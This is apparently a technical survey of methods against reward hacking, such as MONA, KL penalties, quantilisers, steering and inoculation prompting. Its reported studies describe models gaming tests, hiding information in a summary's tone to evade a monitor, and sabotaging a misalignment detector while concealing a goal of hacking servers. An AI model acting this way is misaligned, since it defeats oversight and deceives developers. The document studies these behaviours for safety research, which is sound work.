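| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With full credit the system shows Y, and with her taste held at its natural value it shows X. Holding her taste at that value removes the system's incentive to change it, but doesn't penalise a change. If Y earned 0.6 clicks now, it would score 1.1 to X's 1.0, so the system would show Y and shift her taste anyway.

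Current-reward optimisation and decoupled approval both fit this scheme, with the reward mechanism as the delicate variable, but they set its natural value differently. Current-reward optimisation freezes the variable at its current value, while decoupled approval draws a fresh action from the same policy. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a separate policy that the designers trust. If the designers can't run that simulation, they can use a rule of thumb for how the variable usually changes.

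An ordinary experiment can't measure the natural value. The site can show a reader Y and count her later clicks, but it can't observe how she would have responded if Y had had its other effects while her taste developed as it would have without Y. The same problem arises in nearly every task with more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect.

In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the reward as if the person had stayed on the path, so the agent gained nothing by pushing and took the long path.

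They also tested an agent that acted at random 10 percent of the time. When it accidentally pushed the person in, it took the short path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. They present this as sensible adaptation to changed circumstances. But the agent had no reason to pull the person out either, because it got no credit for its influence on the person's position.

The same weakness appeared in their simulation of a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them and visited more often when its recommendations were good. The researchers treated interests as delicate but let the system build loyalty. Every so often, the best-scoring networks replaced the worst, and the researchers changed only the score used for this selection. Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary scoring,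 with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable change in how loyalty developed.

Even so, interests kept drifting, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. An accurate system shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that was enough to narrow their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only for variables that are stable, meaning that unintended influence on them is unlikely to do much harm. They suggest that political beliefs might qualify, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but add that this assumption could fail if the articles a person currently finds most interesting happen to radicalise her.

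### Replacing later reward with a forecast

A path-specific objective requires the designer to name the variable she is worried about. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts off credit for all later rewards at once. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it against reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action earns its keep only by making a later one pay. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward plus all the reward that follows. MONA credits it with

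r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's opinion of each step. What actually happens afterwards doesn't count.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward when the program passes those tests. Writing the tests earns no immediate reward, whatever kind of tests they are.

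| Tests | Later reward for the program | Overseer's forecast | Ordinary credit | MONA's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because the program can pass them easily, while MONA favours real ones. When the agent writes the program, MONA credits it for passing the tests, so it earns 0.7, while an ordinary agent would have earned 1.0.

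A designer could instead add the overseer's ratings to the ordinary reward, which would work with these numbers because real tests would get 1.5 and trivial ones 1.3. But if a less perceptive overseer rated the trivial tests 0.6, they would get 1.6, more than the real tests. Under MONA the real tests would still get more, 0.8 against 0.6. Even if the overseer saw no difference between them, MONA wouldn't reward the agent more for writing trivial tests. The overseer therefore doesn't have to recognise the cheat, as long as the first step towards it doesn't look better than honest work.

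For the same reason, MONA may keep agents from learning to evade a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that has to make money and discovers that it can do so by sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and ordinary training against the scanner may teach the agent to compress the code so that it gets through. Under MONA, the agent gets credit for compressing the code only if this looks useful to the overseer, and the overseer has no reason to consider it useful.

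### MONA's three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in how they assigned credit.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write varied, correct tests, then a program that solves the problem | Write trivial tests, then a program that does little more than pass them |
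| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary, then use it |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole | Block a camera with a box, then push both boxes in |

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each programming problem. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Over ten training runs, ordinary training produced higher observed rewards than MONA but worse programs,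 as judged by separate tests the agent never saw.

The researchers constructed the loan data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. MONA agents scored close to 0.4. Ordinary agents scored higher and avoided the penalties by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary. They described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English, because the correct decision for English applicants in this data was to reject. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, performance fell sharply for the ordinary agents but didn't change for the MONA agents.

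The hints were partly a private code that the agent learned to read during training. Early on, an untrained copy of the model could use the summaries about as well as the agent could, but later the agent did clearly better. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The monitor may therefore have contributed little to the secrecy, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about the effects of monitors.

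In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to plan. With accurate approval, an agent trained to plan one step ahead behaved as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent began to hack. They also started MONA training from a policy that already hacked every time, and the policy unlearned the hack, which suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering it.

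*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares ordinary training with MONA for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, agents hacked in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA and perfect approval, they never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath took these figures from data released with the original code, so they confirm what the first team measured but are not an independent replication.

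Heath then replaced perfect approval with a learned substitute. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another the chance that it belonged to hacking, and the approval score was the first estimate minus the second. The best run showed no hacking, but it achieved the intended behaviour in only 11.9 percent of cases. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Agents that seldom complete the task have had little chance to learn a cheat that involves completing it twice, so these trials don't settle whether learned approval is safe.

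### When the forecast depends on results

An overseer who is unsure how useful an action is might prefer to test it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the summary's approval score. The agent again learned to hack the reward, writing summaries whose tone led the frozen model to take nationality into account, even though the agent's own later decisions no longer affected its credit for the summary.

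Approval therefore has to reflect whether an action looks sensible in advance. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. The most cautious overseer asks whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without observing what the agent does next. If the overseer plays out the whole task and rewards the action for the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

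Using a more capable forecaster is also risky. Suppose the overseer sets up a market in which people bet on how much reward a loan summary will lead to. Some traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

This advice conflicts with another remedy for flawed feedback. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing people the simulated outcome of an AI system's advice before they rate it, which makes flattery less rewarding. MONA does not prevent flattery, because flattery can succeed in a single reply. Showing raters the outcome may fix that problem but give the agent a reason to arrange outcomes that look good. Farquhar and colleagues would keep approval independent of outcomes and use other methods against single-step hacks.

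### What the designer has to get right

Each of these designs replaces the problem of detecting bad behaviour with that of specifying which effects the agent should be credited for, and mistakes in that specification can be hard to see. Suppose article Y also makes the reader anxious, which makes her click more. Of the 0.4 extra clicks that Y brings later, 0.2 come through her taste and 0.2 through her mood. If the designer holds only taste at its natural value, Y gets 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and beats X again. The diagram would look complete to anyone who hadn't thought of mood. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and that some variables, such as beliefs, are hard to observe.

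MONA needs a less detailed diagram, but the designer has to choose the size of a step. If writing a whole program counts as one step, an agent can hard-code the answers the tests check for and still get credit under MONA. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. That could take a lot of work, because each step would need its own forecast, and the Qwen team's coding agent averaged 130 steps per task by the end of its training.

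The forecast can also be wrong in the agent's favour. If the overseer gives ten neat but trivial tests a 0.9, MONA will train the agent to write them. The agent also still has a reason to influence its current rating, for instance by describing its action persuasively. In Camera Dropbox, random errors in the approval scores made it harder for short-sighted agents to learn the task. Within a limited range, longer training horizons could make up for even large errors without leading to hacking. Very inaccurate approval was worse at preventing hacking than no approval.

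Even with accurate approval, MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will never hack over several steps. The agent might do so by accident if the preparation for a hack also looked useful. A language model may also do so because of plans or habits from its earlier training that MONA did not encourage. The diagram shows only what the credit calculation gives the agent an incentive to do.

This protection also prevents the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Suppose an unusual program design would lead to a reward of 0.95 and a conventional one to 0.7, but the overseer sees no point in the unusual design and rates it 0.3, compared with 0.6 for the conventional one. MONA then trains the agent to use the conventional design, and the reward is 0.25 lower. MONA would probably also have trained AlphaGo not to play its 37th move, since experts at first took it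 for a mistake. The agent can still surpass people to some extent, because recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval scores equal the return an expert would go on to earn, perfect training produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert's.

A designer whose reward is exact, as in Go, would give up that extra skill and gain nothing in return. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for 2025 systems, whose mistakes they considered detectable and not yet catastrophic. They recommended better monitoring first, except where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

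## Limiting how hard the reward is pursued

A designer who distrusts gains that require very unusual behaviour can keep the reward as it is and limit how far training moves the policy to raise it. She chose the reward because it seemed to match her goal on behaviour she could picture, so it is most likely to be wrong about behaviour she has never seen. Unlike changing how training assigns credit, this approach doesn't require her to name the effects that shouldn't count or find an overseer who can judge each step.

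### The KL penalty and its solution

The standard recipe for training language models on human feedback already includes such a limit, the KL penalty, whose weight is β. For a given prompt, the policy that best balances reward against this penalty has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer y starts with its probability under the base policy, and the reward multiplies it. Z is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

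E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy that training chooses. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy does better than π*. Marklund and colleagues, who include a version of this proof, measure optimisation pressure as 1/β.

In the program-repair example, editing the tests scores 0.1 more than a full repair. When β is 0.1, that advantage makes editing 2.7 times more common relative to full repair than it was in the base policy. When β is 0.02, the factor is 148. The formula gives these results for the four strategies:

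| β | Full repairs | Hard-coding or edited tests | Average test score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% | 2% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 6% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 73% | 27% | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 16% | 84% | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The test score rises all the way down the table, so a designer who sees only that column has no reason to stop at 0.1. Even at 0.1, cheating is six times as common as it was before training. The penalty discourages rare behaviour, but a high enough reward can always outweigh it.

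### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a firmer limit called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's behaviour by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q.

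This gives a guarantee that holds however wrong the reward is. Let h(y) be the harm that behaviour y does, which is zero or more. Behaviour in the top fraction becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest never happens. The average harm is therefore

Σ π_q(y) h(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) h(y) = (1/q) × (average harm under the base policy)

The bound doesn't depend on the reward, so it also covers harms that nobody has thought of. If the base policy edits the tests in 0.5 percent of attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 edits them in at most 10 percent.

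On the program-repair table, a q of 0.32 has the same effect as keeping only attempts that score at least 0.80, so the average true value is again about 0.85. This is higher than the KL penalty's maximum of 0.77, because the quantiliser drops the partial repairs without favouring the cheats over the full repairs. The average true value falls to 0.55 with a q of 0.05, and to 0.025 with a q of 0.02, the same as with a threshold of 0.95.

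Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n that the policy writes, so its probability can be at most n times what it was under the policy. This limit is useful when n is 10, but almost useless when n is 22,000 or more, as it was in some of Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments.

The bound is only as good as the base policy. The Qwen team's coding agent showed signs of fitting its programs to visible tests in 30 percent of attempts. If those attempts scored highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.3 that used this agent as its base policy would choose only from them.

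The limit on harm also depends on whether the designer ranks single steps or whole courses of action. If an agent takes ten steps and picks from the better half of its options at each one, a harmful sequence of steps can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base policy. To keep the original bound, she has to rank whole courses of action. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise an objective, points out that the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so no agent could rank them all. She can instead draw 1,000 complete attempts from the base policy and choose at random among the best 50, but she then has to generate 1,000 attempts to get one. A network trained to behave like a quantiliser directly would need less computation to run, but a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how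 to train one is an open problem.

### How much pressure is right

Besides their bound on information, Marklund and colleagues proved a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information a reward is allowed to carry about the true goal, some reward within that limit, optimised at some level of pressure, does better on average than the base policy. The only condition is that the base policy sometimes has options that differ in true value.

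The proof uses the fact that, when pressure first rises above zero, average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true value in the base policy's behaviour. In the program-repair example, this covariance is about 0.015, so a very weak pressure (β = 1) raises average true value by roughly that amount, from 0.68 to 0.69.

The theorem proves that a suitable reward exists, but not that the designer has one. Marklund and colleagues construct theirs by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward, which guarantees a positive covariance between the two. If a real proxy had a negative covariance with the goal, pursuing it even slightly would do harm. The theorem also provides no way to find how hard to pursue the proxy. To find this, the designer needs independent measurements of true value at several levels of optimization, so that she can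 stop when it begins to fall.

### Setting the penalty from a correlation

*Correlated Proxies* offers a formula for the amount. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. It defines reward hacking as any case where optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. By these definitions, the test score in the repair example is a reasonable proxy, with a correlation of about 0.61, but it is hackable because maximising it lowers the true value to −0.50.

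Let c be the correlation, and let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. For any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/c) · [(gain in proxy)/σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) · χ²)]

The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, χ², which measures distance from the base policy as KL does but gives much more weight to large increases in a behaviour's frequency. KL averages the logarithm of how many times more common each behaviour has become, while χ² averages the multiple itself, minus 1. Behaviour that becomes 1,000 times more common enters the KL average as 6.9 and the χ² average as 999.

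To make the right-hand side as large as possible, the designer maximises the proxy minus σ_proxy · √(1 − c²) · √χ². In the repair example, this gives 92 percent full repairs and 8 percent cheats. The bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.76, and the actual value is 0.83.

But the designer has to know c, and the rare cheats she wants to guard against lower it. Suppose she estimates c from 30 attempts by the base policy. There is a 55 percent chance that none of them is a cheat. If none is, the test scores match the true values perfectly, her estimate of c is 1, and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

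### Limiting the situations an agent reaches

The usual KL penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the base policy's, one situation at a time. *Correlated Proxies* shows how this can fail in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each reading stays close to the base policy in every decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The remedy is to penalise differences in how often the policies reach each situation and what they do there.

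The table shows the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs, except for the base policy, which was not trained on the proxy.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
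| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that came from optimising the proxy freely, but only the second improved treatment in the glucose simulation. In the pandemic simulation, it closed only 11 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. The figures overstate how well every method would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure true reward that well would have less need for a proxy.

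For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt it sees. They differ when an agent uses tools or holds a long conversation. Comparing how often policies reach each situation is difficult in practice, because nobody can calculate those frequencies exactly. *Correlated Proxies* estimates them by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, but a strong policy might learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

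### When extreme rewards are too common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that chance is 1/t² under the base policy, and a new policy raises it to 10/t but otherwise behaves the same. The last column shows the KL divergence if the new policy's chance were still 10/t but the base policy's were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed.

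| t | Chance under the base policy | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence | KL divergence without the heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In every row, the extreme outcomes contribute at least 10 to the average reward. With the heavy tail, the policy incurs almost no penalty for them. If those rewards come from errors in the reward model, the score rises sharply while the work stays about as good as the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but in their theorem training simply achieves nothing, which is a catastrophe only if the outcomes with the mistaken scores are themselves harmful.

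They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. One gave roughly bell-shaped scores to 16,000 answers from a chat model, which suggests light tails. They then searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best string in 1 percent of answers would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward.

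Light tails are not enough to prevent over-optimisation, however, because Gao and colleagues saw it in reward models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors depend on the quality of the answer. For example, a reward model could score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores would go to mediocre answers whose errors happened to raise their scores.

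Putting upper and lower limits on the reward removes the heavy tail. A test score between 0 and 1 already has such limits, so this particular failure can't affect the repair example. For a stock-trading agent, the limits create a new problem. The reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, so the agent has no incentive to keep a loss already past that point from becoming ruinous.

### Keeping updates in a trusted direction

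A designer can also restrict how training changes the network. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's original weights from its current ones and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change. In a run without reward hacking, the main directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

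Their method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the directions in which the weights move. During reward training, it discards the part of each update that falls outside those directions. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model using 24,379 mathematics problems, with a loophole in the prompts that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

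| Method | Peak | After one pass through the problems | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training, another way to stabilise learning | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All the runs included a light KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), which didn't prevent ordinary training from collapsing. The difference after two passes is too large to be measurement noise. But Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one type of loophole. Using more trusted directions gave the model more freedom to learn but weakened the protection. With five or ten, the method only delayed exploitation of the loophole until about step 200. The method also needs examples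 that the designer knows are clean, and the trusted directions may leave out legitimate skills that those examples don't exercise.

### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA goes further by designing agents that don't maximise at all. Each agent instead has an aspiration, which in the simplest case is a target for the average total of some quantity. The target is not a minimum, because an agent with only a minimum to meet could still maximise.

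The agent first works out the lowest and highest averages it could achieve from each situation. If its model of the world is right, it can hit any target between the two. It picks one action whose expected result is at or below the target and another whose expected result is at or above it, mixes them in the right proportion, and adjusts the target after each step.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent goes to a market that sells apples in packs of three, and can buy one pack or two. Public transport has a 2/3 chance of getting it there in time, so the trip can yield between 2 and 4 apples on average. Suppose its target is 3, halfway between 2 and 4. If the agent arrives in time, its new target is halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5, so it buys one pack or two with equal probability. Over many trips it averages 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples.

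A target alone doesn't exclude bad methods. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level, and meets the target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Similarly, a program repair agent with a target score of 0.75 could meet it by doing partial and full repairs equally often, and this work would be worth 0.75. It could also meet the target by editing the tests in 37.5 percent of attempts and doing partial repairs in the rest, but this work would be worth only 0.19.

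Many policies can usually meet a target, whereas few maximise a reward, so the designer can choose policies with less variable results or less impact on their surroundings. Replacing the single target with a range, such as 3 to 4 apples, gives her even more choice. But she then depends on the safety criterion to rule out policies that edit tests, and experience with side-effect penalties shows that a good criterion is hard to write. SatisfIA's guarantee also assumes an explicitly programmed decision procedure and an accurate model of the world. It doesn't apply to today's language models, because they choose their actions with a trained network.

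### The cost to good ideas nobody has tried

The main objection to all these limits is that they also exclude good strategies that people haven't thought of. Suppose a brilliant repair to the program scores 1.00, is worth 1.00, and occurs once in 100,000 attempts under the base policy. With a KL penalty and β at 0.1, training raises its frequency to about 7 in 100,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.05 can use it at most once in 5,000 attempts. Each method multiplies the probability of this repair and the probability of editing the tests by the same factor, because the factor depends only on how common a behaviour is and how well it scores.

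Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an agent's capability also limits the value it can produce, and they call reducing the risk without losing that value an important open problem. The loss varies a good deal by task. The base policy already does a full repair in 30 percent of attempts, so a mild limit is enough to make good work common. A company that wants routine repairs therefore loses little, but a laboratory that wants a new drug may lose its main reason for using the agent.

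One reply is to loosen the limit gradually, by training for a while and then treating the new policy as the base. Deng and colleagues report early positive results from updating their trusted directions in this way. With a KL penalty, however, each round multiplies a strategy's probability by exp(r/β) again, so ten rounds at β = 0.2 produce exactly the same policy as one round with a penalty a tenth as large (β = 0.02), and that policy has a true value of 0.03.

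Gradual loosening helps only if someone checks the policy before it becomes the new base. If the designer ran one round at β = 0.1 and removed every cheat from the result, the remaining repairs would be worth 0.87 on average, and the next round would start without any cheats to amplify. She doesn't have to foresee the cheats, but she does have to recognise them when they appear and tell them apart from brilliant repairs that look just as strange.

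## Telling the model which gains are intended

A language model can follow written instructions, so its designers can tell it which high-scoring strategies they would reject. A KL penalty or a quantiliser does not provide this information. Designers can add an instruction such as "do not edit the tests" to the prompt when the model is in use. They can also do so during training, where the wording of the prompt affects what the model learns from each reward.

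### Instructions during use

In June 2025, METR tried several instructions on a model prone to reward hacking, and the model hacked in 70 to 95 percent of attempts whatever the wording. Instructions have had a clearer effect in tests on newer models.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave five models three puzzles (Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle) and a small set of files. One file held the solution, and another held the game's source code, which contained an exploitable bug. A program recorded a hack whenever a model opened the solution or used the bug. Some prompts gave only the game's rules, some told the model to follow them, and some explicitly forbade hacking. The hack rate fell with each stronger instruction for all five models but did not reach zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference,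 and two models hacked less under that threat.

Most of the models hacked more as the puzzles got harder, so an instruction that works on easy tasks may fail on difficult ones. In a series of ten Wordle games with memory carried over between games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. The rates are rough because each model had only ten attempts per puzzle and type of prompt. The program also counted a model as hacking if it came across the solution while looking through the files, which Gui might have considered honest.

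A longer instruction did better in an October 2026 study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. Meek, Cox and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a program could pass only by cheating. The honest response was to submit a program that met the description and failed the tests. Without special instructions, the model cheated on 27 percent of these problems, and it solved 75 percent of the same problems when the tests were correct. Adding a written specification that listed principles opposing reward hacking cut the rate of cheating to 2 percent.

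Meek and colleagues expect this effect to weaken in long tasks, where software condenses the earlier text or several agents receive conflicting instructions. They also warn that a hostile prompt may undo most of the improvement. Cheating is easy to recognise in the problems they used, since the tests plainly contradict the description. An instruction not to cheat helps less when the model can't tell that its designers would reject a shortcut.

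### Steering the model's internal activity

Meek and colleagues also tried to prevent hacking without relying on the prompt. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in space, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts. To find a direction for hacking, Meek and colleagues compared sentences in which the model was hacking with sentences in which it declined to.

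The simplest way to steer a model is to add a fixed amount of the chosen direction to every activation. Capping changes only the activations that go too far towards hacking:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ) · v

Here h is the activation, v is the hacking direction, p measures how far h extends in that direction, and τ is a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and p is 5, the formula removes 3 units. If p is 1, it changes nothing, so most of the model's reasoning is unaffected.

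Capping reduced hacking to 3 percent or less, with no significant loss of ability on the ordinary problems. A different direction, trained to make honest continuations more likely and hacks less likely, gave the best result. Adding it to every activation reduced hacking to 0 percent, and the model solved 82 percent of the ordinary problems. The written specification came close to this with far less work, so whether steering is worth the extra work depends on how much the specification's effect fades in long tasks.

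The directions found in coding problems also reduced hacking on 309 tasks in ordinary language, after Meek and colleagues readjusted the thresholds. When they steered the model towards hacking while it wrote short stories, its characters lied more often. The directions therefore seem to capture something broader than cheating on tests, though steering away from hacking made the characters only slightly more honest. All these experiments used one model. The researchers avoided training the model against their measurements because a model can learn to disguise its activations, much as models learned to disguise their reasoning when training penalised it.

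### What a model learns from a rewarded hack

During training, a model may learn to disobey an instruction if doing so earns more reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed hacking and made it less common but didn't prevent it. When hacking was prohibited, the models' reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing.

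Rewarding a hack can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour produces many others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents (made-up articles and papers that resemble ordinary training text). They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program before any test ran, which the grader counted as a pass.

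The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it deliberately wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. In one sample of its reasoning, it said its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and then made up a harmless one to tell the user, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

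*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) lists the three remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. The first was to prevent the hacking, which requires developers to find every loophole. The second was varied safety training based on human feedback. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this training ended the misbehaviour in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The third, called inoculation prompting, reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent even though the model still learned to hack.

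### How inoculation prompting works

Suppose a developer suspects that an agent can edit the tests in some of her program-repair tasks, but she can't find all of those tasks. She adds a sentence to every training prompt saying that any way of passing the tests is acceptable. When the agent edits tests and earns the reward, training makes it more likely to edit tests again, but the prompt allowed the action being reinforced. She removes the sentence before releasing the model.

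If the prompt had forbidden editing the tests, the same reward would have reinforced disobedience. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that strict warnings against hacking led to far more misalignment than prompts that encouraged hacking. They think this is because the model has learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. If it cheats against instructions, training may strengthen both the cheating and the behaviour associated with it.

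A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the prompt's wording could matter. Suppose training works like an observer who sees a hack and infers what kind of assistant produced it. The observer starts 99 percent sure the assistant is well-behaved. A malicious assistant hacks 90 percent of the time regardless of the prompt. A well-behaved one hacks 90 percent of the time when the prompt permits hacking, 10 percent when it doesn't mention hacking, and 1 percent when it forbids hacking.

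| Prompt | Chance that the assistant is malicious, after one hack | After two hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Permits hacking | 1% | 1% |
| Doesn't mention hacking | 8% | 45% |
| Forbids hacking | 48% | 99% |

A training algorithm doesn't literally make this inference, and a network may contain nothing that corresponds to a malicious assistant. But the calculation explains why a prohibition that fails to prevent hacking could be worse than no prohibition. It also shows that the permission helps only if it explains the hack. If a model would have hacked under any prompt, its hack gives the observer the same evidence of malice whatever the prompt permits.

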